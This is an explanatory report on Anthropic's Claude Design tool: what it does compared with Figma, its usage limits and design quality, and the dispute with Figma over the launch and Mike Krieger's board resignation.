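# Claude Design, Figma and the fear that Anthropic will compete with its own customers

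## What do Anthropic and Figma sell, and how were they tied before April 2026?

Claude Design is a tool for making prototypes, slides and web pages by typing requests to an AI model. Anthropic, the American company that trains the Claude family of models, released it on 17 April 2026. The release led to a quarrel with Figma, whose software many companies use to design their apps and websites. Figma was a paying customer of Anthropic's, had connected its software to Claude, and until three days before the release had an Anthropic executive on its board. Figma and the press both called the relationship a partnership, a word that covered several quite different arrangements. Some founders of other companies that build on Anthropic's models took the episode as a warning that Anthropic might compete for their customers too.

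### Figma's canvas and how Figma charges for it

Dylan Field and Evan Wallace, who met as students at Brown University, started Figma in 2012 and launched its design program three years later. Designers then mostly worked alone and emailed files to one another. Figma runs in a web browser, so everyone with the link sees the same file and several people can edit it at once. A designer lays out an app's screens, colleagues comment or move things around, and a developer reads off the measurements and code. Teams also keep their design system there, which is the set of approved colours, fonts, spacing rules and reusable parts they use to build new screens. Figma counted more than 13 million monthly users in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed in July 2025 before selling shares to the public. Only about a third of them were designers, and roughly 30% were developers.

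Figma built more products around the canvas, adding a whiteboard called FigJam in 2021, a workspace for developers called Dev Mode in 2023, a slide tool in 2024 and four more products in 2025. One of those four, Figma Make, turns a written description or an existing design into a working prototype, a draft of an app that people can click through and test before anyone builds the real one. Figma was therefore already selling a tool that makes prototypes when Anthropic released its own.

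Most of Figma's revenue comes from seats, which are single-user licences paid for by the month or year. According to Figma's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, viewing and commenting are free, a Collab seat covers the whiteboard and slides, a Dev seat adds the developers' workspace, and a Full seat gives access to everything, including Make. Revenue rose from $749 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2025. Figma (2025) set its offering price at $33 a share, and the shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 31 July 2025.

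### What Anthropic sells, and what Figma bought

Anthropic sells other software companies the use of its models through an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends a request to the model and gets the answer back. It bills for this by the token, a small unit of text. It also sells finished products to the people who use them: subscriptions to the Claude assistant, and Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's code and runs commands. Anthropic was open about wanting to expand its product business. When it hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, as chief product officer in May 2024, PYMNTS reported that the company was expanding its applications for businesses and wanted a wider audience for Claude.

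Figma bought models from Anthropic. *Figma transforms ideas into interactive software with Claude*, a case study Anthropic wrote to attract other customers, describes how two products that Figma launched in 2025 use Claude. In Figma Sites, which publishes designs as live websites, a designer can select an element and ask in plain words for it to tilt when the mouse passes over it, and Claude writes the code. In Make, Claude writes the whole prototype. The case study is full of praise, as expected of marketing, but it is good evidence that Anthropic supplied Figma. It also shows that, before April 2026, a Figma engineer was vouching for Claude as a designer. The engineer, who worked on Make, said that earlier models had been intelligent but "lacked taste", and that Anthropic's had both.

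The way Figma pays for Claude explains much of its later pricing. Suppose a product manager asks Make for a booking page. Figma sends Claude the request, along with any design the manager has attached, and runs the code Claude returns as a prototype in the manager's browser. Anthropic charges Figma for every token that goes in or comes out, but the manager's employer has paid Figma a fixed price for the seat. A manager who makes fifty booking pages therefore costs Figma far more than one who makes two, and brings in no more revenue.

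Gerut (2026), in *Figma investors cheer 40% growth, ties to Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Figma's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service, fell from roughly 92% early in 2025 to 86% in the fourth quarter. The company attributed the drop to the cost of running AI models at scale. The margin held at 86% from the third quarter to the fourth, even though the number of people using Make each week grew by 70% in the fourth. Chief financial officer Praveer Melwani credited cheaper infrastructure per user.

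Figma's remedy was AI credits, the units in which it meters the use of its AI features. It introduced credits across all seats in 2025 without enforcing the limits, and planned to start enforcing them in March 2026. After that, a customer who ran out could buy a further subscription of credits or pay as it used them. About three quarters of the customers paying Figma more than $10,000 a year were using credits every week, according to Gerut. The change moved Figma partly from charging per seat to charging for work done by models, which is also how Anthropic charges Figma.

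In its annual report, Figma wrote that it relied primarily on "off-the-shelf foundational models", meaning general-purpose models that other companies train, and that it expected to speed up work on its own models. Anthropic was one of several suppliers. OpenAI's models also ran on Figma's platform, and Figma Weave, an image and video tool that Figma bought in 2025, lets users choose among models from several developers. But the case study leaves little doubt that Claude was a favourite for turning requests into working code, which is Make's central task.

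Anthropic was also a Figma customer. Figma's prospectus named Claude, along with Google Maps and Netflix, among the products designed in Figma. Neither company's purchase of the other's software implied a promise to stay out of the other's market.

### Connecting Claude to the canvas

Separately from the sale of models, integrations let people who used both companies' products move work between them. The integrations used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models read from and act in other software. Kenny's *Claude Code + Figma for non-technical designers* dates the test version of Figma's MCP server to June 2025 and lists Claude Code among the first tools that could connect to it. Before that, a developer had to describe a design to the coding agent in words. With the server, the developer pastes in a link to part of a Figma file, and the agent reads the components,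 spacing and structure directly and writes matching code.

In January 2026 Anthropic added the connection to its public directory of tools for Claude. The listing, Anthropic's *Figma* (2026), also describes turning designs into code. Figma's annual report describes its app in Claude, and a similar one in ChatGPT, as helping it reach new types of users.

On 17 February 2026 Figma announced an integration that moved work in the opposite direction, from code to design. According to TechInformed, a developer who has built an interface with Claude Code can capture it while it is running, whether on the public site, a test server or their own machine, and turn it into editable frames on the Figma canvas. Colleagues can then take the frames apart and rearrange them, which they couldn't do with a screenshot. This mattered commercially because by early 2026 a good deal of software began as a request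 to a coding agent, with no designer involved, and a team working that way might never open Figma. The integration gave such a team a reason to use Figma after the interface was built.

Gerut's report in *Fortune* called the Claude Code integration a partnership. But when Heath (2026), in *Figma's answer to the AI software sell-off*, asked Field whether it reflected a formal commercial partnership with Anthropic, Field called it "pretty much purely organic". He said Figma's people had talked with the engineers and marketing had joined in later. His answer is believable, partly because he gave it shortly before an earnings call at which investors wanted to hear how closely Figma was working with the AI companies, and a signed alliance would have sounded better to them. But he was describing only the Claude Code integration. Figma also bought Claude for use in its own products, and that relationship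 was clearly commercial.

Figma's integration with Claude Code was not exclusive. Field told Heath that he wanted to do the same with many other coding tools. OpenAI (2026) announced an equivalent link between Figma and Codex, its coding agent, nine days after the Claude Code announcement. By 6 March, users of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot could also send their interfaces to Figma, according to GitHub's *Figma MCP server can now generate design layers from VS Code* (2026). Figma had good reason to accept work from every coding agent, since doing so kept it from depending on any one of them.

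### An Anthropic executive on Figma's board

Krieger's seat on Figma's board was the closest of the ties, and the only one that brought a duty of loyalty. He became a director in July 2025, shortly before the share offering, while he was still Anthropic's chief product officer. The other directors nominated him unanimously. Figma told investors it chose him for his experience building and growing products. It also disclosed his job at Anthropic, so anyone who bought shares in the offering could have known that a senior executive of one of Figma's suppliers sat on its board.

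Figma classed Krieger as an independent director. Under the stock exchange's rules, this means that the director has no material relationship with the company that would compromise his independence from its management. The term can mislead, because it doesn't rule out his employer selling a competing product. Krieger's position would not have seemed unusual in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic sold models to Figma and had no design tool on the market.

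Figma's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the terms of the appointment. Krieger received 48,179 share units, worth about $1.5 million when granted, which he would earn in three yearly portions from August 2026. The board met nine times in 2025, and every director attended at least three quarters of the board and committee meetings held during their term. In February 2026 Krieger also joined the committee that sets executives' pay. Directors ordinarily see a company's plans and budgets well before the public does, so this was a much closer tie than a software connector that any developer can install. He resigned on 14 April 2026, before the first portion was due, and forfeited all the units.

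In the same document, US rules require Figma to list every deal above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Figma listed some fairly small deals, such as payments of about $150,000 in 2025 to Netlify, a web-hosting company in which a large Figma shareholder had a stake, but none with Anthropic. Figma must have paid Anthropic something, because Claude was running in Make throughout the period. Most likely, Figma judged that Krieger had no material interest of his own in the purchases. The list therefore doesn't show how much money passed between the two companies.

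### The sell-off of early 2026

In the first weeks of 2026, well before Claude Design appeared, investors sold software shares heavily because they feared that AI models would soon do the work customers paid software firms to do. According to Gerut, the sector had lost roughly $1 trillion in value from its recent highs by 18 February, including more than $285 billion that month. Shares of Intuit, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce all fell.

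Figma fell further than most. Its shares had climbed above $140 after the offering and stood at about $23 in mid-February, a loss of more than 80%. Fear of AI explains only part of that loss, because the high was more than four times the offering price and owed much to excitement about a new listing. Measured from the $33 offering price, the loss was about 30%, still a poor result for a company growing as fast as Figma was. Fourth-quarter revenue was up 40% on the year before. Net dollar retention, which tracks how much existing customers spend compared with a year earlier, was 136%, the highest in ten quarters. Investors saw no damage in the sales figures but were marking the shares down for damage they expected later. When Figma published those results on 18 February, the price rose 15% in after-hours trading.

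In the annual report it filed that month, Figma warned shareholders that developments in AI could harm its business. Its description of the competition included AI-driven tools that shorten the path from design to code, but named no companies.

An analyst from Morgan Stanley asked Field more bluntly on the earnings call whether Figma was letting the fox into the henhouse by working so openly with Anthropic, and where the dividing line was between Figma and the AI labs. Field answered that he was "excited to lean in" to the work with Anthropic, and that moving designs into code and back again could set Figma apart. He also pointed out, as Heath reported, that virtually every leading lab already used Figma to design the products people use to access its models. These were reasons for the labs to keep using Figma and for Figma to keep connecting to their tools, but Field did not say where the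 dividing line was. The ties between the two companies, as either had described them in public, did not oblige Anthropic to stay out of Figma's business.

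## What does Claude Design do, and how much of Figma's work can it replace?

Claude Design shows a conversation with Claude on one side of the screen and a canvas on the other. The user asks for a page, a prototype or a set of slides, Claude makes it on the canvas, and the user asks for changes until it is right. By late 2026 the tool could do much of what people, especially non-designers, had used Figma for early in a project. It was far weaker at letting several people edit at once and at keeping a big design system consistent, both of which large design teams need from Figma.

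### One project from start to finish

Suppose a product manager wants to show colleagues a new sign-up flow for their company's app. Claude first needs information about how the company's products look. Anthropic said at the launch that when a team sets up Claude Design, Claude reads the team's code and design files and builds a design system from them. Later projects then use the company's colours, fonts and components automatically. In its *Claude Design admin guide for Team and Enterprise plans*, Anthropic recommends that two to four trusted designers do the setup and check the results before others get access. Without this setup, the designs will work but look generic.

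The manager then tells Claude in the chat how many screens the flow needs, what goes on each and who will use them. Claude asks questions if the request leaves something out. The manager can also attach images and Word, PowerPoint or Excel files, or link the app's code. A web capture tool copies elements from the company's website so the draft looks like the real product.

Claude writes the first version in HTML, the language of web pages, and the canvas runs it, so buttons respond and one screen leads to the next. For *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas recorded the traffic between the browser and Anthropic's servers soon after the launch to see how this worked. The canvas relied on the ordinary Claude model with 30,240 characters of written instructions, 55 tools and a second agent that checks the work. Valiukas concluded that anyone willing to write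 good enough instructions could get most of the same output from Claude Code. If so, Anthropic's head start over a customer like Figma did not depend on a technical secret, because Figma could buy the same model and write its own instructions.

The manager can change the draft in several ways. The chat suits large changes, such as a different order of screens or three alternative layouts. For a small change, such as more space around a button, the manager can click on the button and leave a comment without having to explain which button. The manager can also edit directly, for example by typing over a heading. Claude can also make sliders that change the design's spacing or colours as the manager moves them. It can do this because the sliders, like the design, are code. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Design to speed up graphic design projects* (2026) describes a demonstration in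 which Anthropic's staff made an interactive globe together with controls for its appearance.

When the flow is ready, the manager sends colleagues a link. Anyone with permission to edit can change the design or join the conversation with Claude. The manager can also send the design to Canva, a design tool popular with people who aren't designers, or save it as a PDF, a PowerPoint file or a web page. If the company decides to build the flow, Claude packs the design into a bundle, which a developer passes to Claude Code with a single instruction.

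### Working code and drawn objects

In *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore*, Parrott (2026) traces the choice of HTML to a side project. In autumn 2025 he was the only product designer on a team whose engineers were finishing features much faster than he could design them. He tried giving Claude screenshots and asking it to design the next feature, but the results were poor. Then he asked for HTML and displayed the output beside the chat. The designs improved, and Anthropic's other product designers immediately began using his tool to make interactive prototypes.

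On Figma's main canvas, by contrast, a designer places objects, and the file stores each object's size, position and colour. A button is a rectangle with text on top, and clicking it does nothing until the designer links it to another screen. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark, has AI agents draw in this way. Each agent gets an unfinished Figma file and 90 minutes to complete the design. The agent does this by running small programs inside Figma that create and change frames (the containers that hold a screen or part of one), text, components and the links between screens. The rules forbid agents to write a web page and convert it into Figma objects, so the benchmark tests whether they can produce a file in the form designers work with.

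In HTML, by contrast, a button is an instruction to the browser, which uses layout rules to place the button and runs the attached code when someone clicks it. This makes behaviour easy to produce. For example, a sign-up form may need to look different when it is empty, when the user has mistyped an email address and when the connection fails. Parrott points out that a designer using traditional tools has to draw every state of every screen and link them by hand. Claude can write one form and a few rules for when it changes. The same approach also works for animation, video and 3D graphics, since a web page can hold all of them.

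Arranging things freely is harder in code than on a drawn canvas. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Design*, moving a freely placed element with the keyboard shifts it by one pixel. An element in a row, column or grid swaps places with its neighbour instead, because the layout rule decides where it can sit. A designer who wants to push one card slightly out of line has to change that rule first, whereas on a canvas they can just drag the card. Drawing also makes it easy to spread thirty screens side by side, copy one and try something on the copy, and none of this uses model tokens. But someone then has to turn the drawing into software, and the product may not match it.

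Anthropic and Figma have each been adding features that the other started with. Figma Make writes code, and agents can now draw on Figma's canvas. Claude Design now has artboards, which are separate pages on a shared canvas. Each holds layers of text, shapes and images that the user can select and move. Claude Design looks a good deal like Figma, but its designs are still code. Crosley's *Claude Code /design Skill* reports that each artboard in the version for Claude Code is an HTML file.

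Claude Design has no image model and can't make photographs or illustrations. Parrott calls it a poor fit for logos and advises people to bring in the ones they already have.

### From research preview to every conversation

Anthropic released Claude Design on 17 April 2026 as a research preview, an early version that it expected to change. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the day before. Subscribers to the paid Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans got it at no extra charge, though for Enterprise customers it was off until an administrator turned it on. Claude Design came from Anthropic Labs, the company's group for experimental products. SiliconANGLE reported that Mike Krieger had become the group's co-leader at the start of the year, while he was still on Figma's board.

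The first large update came in June. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors*, describes the changes:

- Users could import one or more existing design systems from a code repository, design files or direct uploads. Claude built with those components and checked its output against the system before showing it.
- A new administrator role allowed a company to approve one standard design system and restrict who could edit it.
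- Users could drag, resize and align elements on the canvas themselves. Edits like these use no tokens, according to Parrott, because Claude doesn't have to write the page again.
- Work could move in both directions between Claude Design and Claude Code. A developer could bring a design system in from existing code, or start a design from the command line.
- Claude Design could send work to more outside tools, including Adobe, Miro, Replit, Vercel and Wix.

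Anthropic also announced that more than one million people used Claude Design in its first week. That is a large number for a product open only to paying subscribers, but it includes people who tried it only once. It can't be compared directly with Figma's 13 million monthly users, many of whom use Figma because their job requires it.

In June the product was still in beta and off by default for Enterprise customers. A bigger expansion came on 16 September, when Anthropic moved Claude Design into ordinary conversations with Claude. People could then ask for a mock-up in any chat without knowing that a separate design tool existed. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) lists it on every plan from that date, including the free one. On 15 October Anthropic turned it on by default for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Claude Design* lists exceptions for organisations set up to handle protected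 health data and those with zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store a customer's requests and answers. The original standalone site is due to close on 14 December 2026.

Anthropic has also added other tools alongside Claude Design. Claude Slides makes presentations, Claude Whiteboards is in beta on paid plans, and Claude Motion is in beta for organisations. SiliconANGLE had suggested in April that Anthropic might add specialised tools, as Figma had done. Figma also sells slide and whiteboard tools, so by the end of the year the two companies' products overlapped more than they had at Claude Design's launch.

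### Usage limits and designs that look alike

One of early users' two main complaints was that they reached the usage limit too quickly. In *Anthropic Drops 'Figma-Killer' as Canva Goes All-In on AI*, Harvey (2026) cites a commenter on a Reddit forum for Claude users who warned that two or three full prompts could use up a week's allowance on the Pro plan. Design Better, a podcast for designers, hit the limit while redesigning a single home page, and noted that a PCWorld writer on the same plan had reached it in about half an hour.

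Claude Design then had a weekly allowance separate from the limits on chat and Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Design subscription usage and pricing* describes Pro as suited to quick explorations and one-off use, and recommends the largest Max plan to designers. The Pro users who ran out may therefore have been on the wrong plan, but Pro was evidently too small for even one serious project. The cause was the same token cost that had reduced Figma's margins, but Anthropic passed it on to users as a usage limit.

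The June update dealt with much of this. Anthropic put Claude Design under the same limits as the rest of Claude, which it expected would give most users more room, and Tarre reports that the average request used fewer tokens after the update. In *Claude Design Overhaul*, Ahmed describes giving up on the tool because of the limits and returning after the change. The shared limit most helps people who rarely use Claude for anything else, because they can use the whole allowance for design. A developer who spends the day in Claude Code may have little left for design, and a long design session will use up allowance needed for coding.

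The second complaint was that the designs looked alike. Harvey's commenters could recognise a Claude design by its serif font, blinking status dot, coloured accent bars and many nested boxes. Users traced the look to a handful of built-in presets. It could appear even when Claude had a company's design system to follow. Southleft's *Claude Design Is Not a Design Systems Tool. That's Okay*, a review published a few days after the launch, describes giving Claude a hand-drawn layout and asking it to use a particular system. Claude reproduced the layout faithfully but added purple-to-blue gradients that were not in the system.

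The update helped companies that had a design system to import, since Claude now checked its work against that system. The problem remained for everyone else. In July Parrott wrote that Claude, left without direction, picks "one of its favorite aesthetics", and added that readers would probably recognise them. He recommended specifying fonts and colours or supplying pictures for inspiration. That works, but it requires style decisions from people who turned to the tool because they had no design training. Other AI tools have a similar problem. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) examined prototypes from five of them, including Lovable and Google's Stitch, and found the designs usable but conventional.

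### How it compares with Figma, task by task

Claude Design has its clearest advantage in early exploration. Parrott asks for ten options at a time, expects most of them to be bad, and has Claude combine the one or two he likes. He has made fifteen versions of a flow to get colleagues' opinions. A designer could draw fifteen versions in Figma, but seldom has the time. Southleft, which criticized much else, praised the wireframes (bare layouts without finished styling) and the feature that turns a sketch on the canvas into a design.

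Some designers had started doing this work outside Figma before Claude Design existed. In February 2026 Edwin Morris, a designer at the trading firm Jane Street, described using Claude Code to build working features directly in the company's software. He reported in Jane Street's *I design with Claude more than Figma now* that his use of Figma had fallen sharply over two months, and that he skipped it entirely for some new apps. Many designers can't work inside their employer's code as Morris did, or would rather not. Claude Design lets people who never touch a code editor work in a similar way.

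The best-known figure for prototypes made by people who aren't designers comes from Brilliant, which makes interactive lessons. In a testimonial that Anthropic published with the launch, Brilliant said its most complex pages took more than 20 prompts to recreate in other tools and only 2 in Claude Design. The claim is plausible for a company whose pages depend on animation and interaction, which suit code particularly well, but it doesn't show that Claude Design is ten times better than Figma Make. Anthropic chose the quotation, and Brilliant doesn't name the other tools in it or explain how close the results were. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of effort, since one long, careful prompt can do the work of ten short ones.

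Chmiel (2026), in *How far does Claude Design get you?*, offers more independent support. A software consultancy spent several weeks using the tool to design a dashboard with many views for managing staff and resources. The design stayed consistent across screens, whereas in the consultancy's experience most other AI tools lose consistency after the first. This matters to non-designers, who may not know how to fix screens that don't match. Many of them also have simpler needs. Syracuse University's *Claude Just Got a Visual Side* suggests that staff use it for course overviews, slide decks and guides for students. Few of them would have used Figma for that work, so PowerPoint is more likely than Figma to lose users here.

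Precise editing has improved the most since April. At launch, users could retype text and adjust the sliders Claude supplied, but had to ask Claude for most other changes. By December the editor had a properties panel, a list of layers, layout guides and commands for grouping and flipping objects. Parrott recommends making the final adjustments by hand, because sizes and alignment are easier to judge by eye than to describe. Parts of the editor are still rough. For example, pressing Delete in the list of layers can remove a different object from the one highlighted. The editor is probably good enough for finishing a prototype, but a designer who spends all day adjusting details would still be better off in Figma, where every object moves freely.

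Figma's shared files put it well ahead when many people work on the same design. Claude Design let colleagues edit and talk to Claude together from the start, but Southleft found it a tool for one person with sharing "bolted on", and worried that teams would produce prototypes separately and then struggle to merge them. Anthropic's December list of known limitations largely supports this assessment. Editing by two or more people at once is "still basic" and may not work reliably, and there is no version history. Users can return to an earlier version only if they asked Claude to save it, which is a serious risk for a large team.

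In its most careful test, the consultancy Southleft gave Claude two of its own large design systems, both as code and as Figma files. It first asked for a control for choosing a range of dates and times, which one of the systems lacked. Claude produced a convincing one using the system's spacing, colours and fonts. Southleft then asked for a banner, which the system already had in five layouts and four variants, but Claude drew a new one. Southleft also found, in the code of a finished dashboard, that Claude had written imitations of the system's buttons and cards instead of importing the real ones.

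The difference matters when a company updates its design system. If a bank changes the shape of its buttons, the change reaches every screen that uses the real button but not those that use an imitation. Southleft has an interest in the matter because it sells design-system work and makes a connector for Figma, but its evidence is the code itself. Its test predates the June update, which addressed the complaint directly with imported components and automatic checks. Anthropic still warns that flaws in a messy codebase or an incomplete file will show up in the results, and that design systems moved over from the standalone site may need cleaning up.

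Even when the import works, Claude Design mostly reads a design system that people maintain somewhere else. Many companies maintain theirs in Figma, which helps Figma keep them as customers. But Claude can also read the system directly from a code repository, so a company whose developers already keep every component in code could stop maintaining a second copy in Figma. This seems a more serious long-term threat to Figma than the quality of any one prototype, though it depends on designers being willing to treat code as the master copy.

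The handoff to engineers depends on which tools they use. If they use Claude Code, the agent receives a working prototype, continues from it and can send changes back. Since August, developers have also been able to ask Claude Code for a canvas of alternative designs, pick one and have Claude build it (Anthropic, 2026). Figma's MCP server offers a similarly direct handoff and works with many companies' agents.

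Neither route turns a prototype into a finished product. Parrott tells people who are building production software to stay in Claude Code. At Jane Street, Morris noticed that his prototypes, unlike rough drawings, looked so complete that reviewers might think the design was final and only the code was open to discussion. His team now treats the prototypes as proposals that anyone can change.

### Does it complement Figma or take its users?

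At the launch, Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that Claude Design was meant to complement design tools like Canva, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic launches Claude Design, and it's trying to work with Canva*. iAfrica also reported Anthropic's position that the product would not replace such tools. The claim was credible for Canva, which gains a user when someone starts a draft in Claude and finishes it in Canva. Canva was the first design company to which users could send their work, and it contributed an approving quotation to the launch.

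In December Anthropic listed more than a dozen outside products that users could send designs to, and Figma was not among them. Designs can still reach Figma. At the launch, heise's *Anthropic introduces Claude Design* reported that Figma could process them further, presumably by capturing the running page, as it had done with work from Claude Code since February. The list doesn't show which company decided against a direct connection. But one would expect a product that "complements" Figma to have one, and Anthropic has built connections to several of Figma's competitors.

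The evidence from professional designers fits Anthropic's claim better. UX Tools (2026) surveyed 1,476 people in the spring, and 82.6% of them used Figma every week. Five of the ten tools they used most were AI products, including Claude and Figma Make. So many designers had adopted AI without giving up Figma. The survey came before Claude Design, but Southleft later tested the product and found it a good prototype generator, though not a "Figma killer".

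Professional designers are only about a third of Figma's users, however. Anthropic's launch announcement said founders, product managers and marketers would benefit, and many of Figma's users outside design teams do those jobs. They are the easiest users for Figma to lose, because their prototypes need to persuade colleagues more than to follow every rule of a design system, and they seldom need exact control over an object's position. Since September they have been able to make such prototypes on Claude's free plan, within its limits.

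How much money Figma could lose depends on what these people were paying for. Viewing files and commenting on them is free, so Figma loses no revenue when a manager who did only that leaves. The revenue at risk comes from Full seats bought so that non-designers could use Make, and from the cheaper Collab seats that cover slides and whiteboards, where Anthropic now has products of its own. Some of these customers will stay because they still need Figma to open their design team's files.

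Parrott described another way Figma could lose work. He told Fast Company Middle East that people used to bring him half-sketched ideas, but with AI tools a team can decide whether an idea is worth pursuing before it takes up much of a designer's time. Designers would then never see some of the ideas they once had to draw. That is useful to their employer, which may buy fewer new Figma seats as it grows without cancelling the ones it has. Figma would have trouble noticing this loss and even more trouble tracing it to Claude Design.

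## What did Anthropic tell Figma, and what did Dylan Field accuse it of?

Anthropic asked Figma to be a launch partner for Claude Design and at first described a limited tool, according to the technology news site The Information. Days before the launch, Anthropic told Figma that the tool would do more, and Figma pulled out. Three days after the launch, Dylan Field told a private audience that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid". Anthropic's launch announcement and Figma's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) show when Claude Design launched and when Mike Krieger left Figma's board, but the published account of the talks comes from unnamed sources.

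The Information published that account in June 2026, and The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like Microsoft's* summarised it. The Information had also broken the news of the tool on 14 April, when Palazzolo's *Anthropic is preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7* reported that a launch could come that week. Field's remark first appeared on 23 April in the newsletter Upstarts Media, in Konrad's *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (2026).

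| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the launch | Anthropic asks Figma and Canva to be launch partners and describes a limited preview | Unnamed people familiar with the talks, in The Information's June report |
| Days before the launch | Anthropic says the tool will include shared editing and high-precision editing, and Figma withdraws | The same people |
| 14 April | Krieger resigns from Figma's board | Figma's filing |
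| 14 April | News of the coming design tool gets out | Palazzolo, citing one source |
| 17 April | Anthropic releases Claude Design | Anthropic's announcement |
| 20 April | Field criticises Anthropic at a private event | Two people in the room, cited by Konrad |

### The invitation and the change of plan

A launch partner agrees to appear in another company's product announcement, usually with an approving quote and often with an integration between the two products. The partner gets publicity and perhaps new users, and the other company gets an endorsement from a company its customers trust. Figma's endorsement would have been very useful to Anthropic because it would have suggested to designers that the best-known company in their field did not see Claude Design as a threat.

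The Information's sources said Anthropic had first described a limited preview feature without shared editing or high-precision editing, which lets a person adjust one element exactly without asking the model to do it. Both are among the main things design teams pay Figma for. Someone using a tool without them would end up with a rough draft and might well finish it in Figma, but with both they could do more of the work in Claude.

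Before the change, an executive who agreed to be quoted endorsing the product could expect it to send work to Figma. By the week of the launch, the same quotation would have recommended a competitor. The Decoder says more bluntly that Anthropic expanded the features so much that the product competed directly with its partners' products.

Anthropic's launch announcement supports the end of this story. It lists group editing and direct controls among the features. It doesn't mention Figma, but it includes a quotation from Canva and an option to export to Canva. That fits with Figma having withdrawn, but the announcement would look the same if Figma had never agreed to take part. It also can't show what Anthropic had told Figma some weeks earlier.

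Both features were rudimentary in April, and "high-precision editing" overstated what users got. But Figma may not have known how rough the features would be, and would have cared more about where Anthropic was heading than about how well the first release worked.

There is some reason for caution about the sources, because the account favours Figma, and people there would have known these details and had a motive to pass them on. Somebody at Canva or Anthropic could also have supplied them. The public versions leave open who spoke for Anthropic, whether anyone signed anything, and whether Anthropic volunteered that the two features would be missing or only said so when Figma asked. That last question matters a good deal for judging Anthropic's candour, because a company that volunteers a limit is offering reassurance, and has more of an obligation to correct that statement promptly than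 one that has answered a passing question about the current build.

### Krieger's job and his resignation

Press reports disagreed about Krieger's role at Anthropic when he resigned from Figma's board. TechCrunch's *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board after reports he will offer a competing product* called him chief product officer in April, and The Decoder still did in June. Konrad correctly described him as co-lead of Labs and, until recently, chief product officer. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* had announced in January that Krieger was joining Labs to build products alongside Ben Mann, and that Ami Vora would lead the product organisation. Hayden Field's *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (The Verge, 2026) added that Krieger's new title would be "member of technical staff" and that he would report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

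Krieger's new title brought him closer to the conflict, though it sounds like a step down. A chief product officer is responsible for everything a company sells, whereas as co-lead of Labs, Krieger was jointly in charge of the group that made Claude Design. He didn't necessarily design it or run it day to day. According to *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, an article in the newsletter Sources about an interview with him in May, the Labs project he was leading himself was about agents that work on long tasks.

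Figma's proxy statement does not explain why he left. Its description of the compensation committee gives the date he left the committee and the board, but does not mention his job. The omission is not very suspicious, because US securities rules require a company to explain a director's resignation only when he leaves over a disagreement about how the company operates. A director who leaves because his employer is about to sell a competing product has no such disagreement, so the company only has to report that he left.

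The competing product is still by far the most likely reason Krieger resigned. He had taken on a committee role in February, which would be odd if he planned to leave two months later, and he resigned three days before his own group's design tool came out. It is less clear why he resigned when he did. Figma disclosed the resignation on the day The Information reported that the tool was coming. TechCrunch's headline placed the departure after the report, but a same-day disclosure doesn't show that either caused the other. Reporters normally ask companies for comment before they publish, so both companies may have known that the story was about to appear. Anthropic's late news about editing and Figma's withdrawal from the launch may have prompted the resignation instead. All of this happened within a few days, and the public record does not give the order.

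In some later accounts, including one in Sources, Krieger left Figma's board after the launch, but Figma's filing contradicts them. He was a director while Anthropic was building Claude Design and left before Anthropic began offering it to customers.

### A director whose employer becomes a rival

Figma is incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to be careful and loyal. Loyal directors put the company's interests ahead of their own and those of anyone else they work for. They may not use what they learn in the boardroom to help another business, so Krieger could not tell Anthropic about Figma's plans. He also had a duty to keep Anthropic's secrets, so he could not freely tell Figma about an unreleased product.

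Under these duties, a person may work for one company and sit on the board of another, even if the two start to compete. When a conflict arises, the director is expected to tell the board that he has one, which he can do without revealing his employer's secrets. He then recuses himself, which means he stays out of the relevant discussions and does not receive the papers for them. Recusal works while the conflict is narrow. Once the employer competes with the company's main business, there is little left for the director to discuss, and he normally resigns.

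Martin Peers, writing in The Information after the resignation, called it Figma's "Apple moment". The precedent is Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, who left Apple's board in the summer of 2009, a month after Google introduced the Chrome operating system and 11 months after its Android software first appeared on a phone. Apple's Steve Jobs said publicly that Schmidt was leaving because of Google's expansion, and that he would have had to sit out ever larger parts of the board's meetings. Schmidt had stayed for most of a year after the two companies became visible rivals. Krieger did better by leaving before the rival product was on sale. But a director can do the most harm while his employer's product is still secret, because the board doesn't yet know what to avoid discussing in front of him.

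That period may have lasted several months. When Parrott began his side project in the autumn of 2025, Krieger was in charge of product at Anthropic and had recently joined Figma's board. An unofficial experiment by one designer would hardly have obliged Krieger to act, even if he knew of it. The conflict became serious when Labs assigned staff to the project, after an offsite meeting where everyone used the tool to make slides for their pitches. Parrott doesn't date the meeting, but it probably took place in early 2026, since Labs had only recently grown beyond a very small team. If so, Krieger joined Figma's compensation committee around the time his own group at Anthropic was taking up a design product.

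It is not publicly known whether Krieger told Figma's board about the conflict or left the room for any discussions. Figma's code of conduct applies to directors, and a board committee reviews any proposed exemption from it, but boards don't normally publish their recusals. Figma's management also knew something of Anthropic's plans by the time of the partnership talks. If Anthropic invited Figma to join the launch several weeks ahead, Field knew during those weeks that Anthropic was making a design tool, and Krieger was still a director. Field chaired the board and controlled a majority of shareholders' votes, so he was in a position to ask Krieger to step back, but he may have thought it unnecessary for a limited preview.

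A separate law, the Clayton Act, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless their competing sales are small. Krieger's title matters because the law defines an officer as someone the board elects or chooses, which might well describe a chief product officer but fits a member of technical staff poorly. The law also allows a year to resolve a conflict that arises after a director's appointment, so it is unlikely to have forced Krieger out that week.

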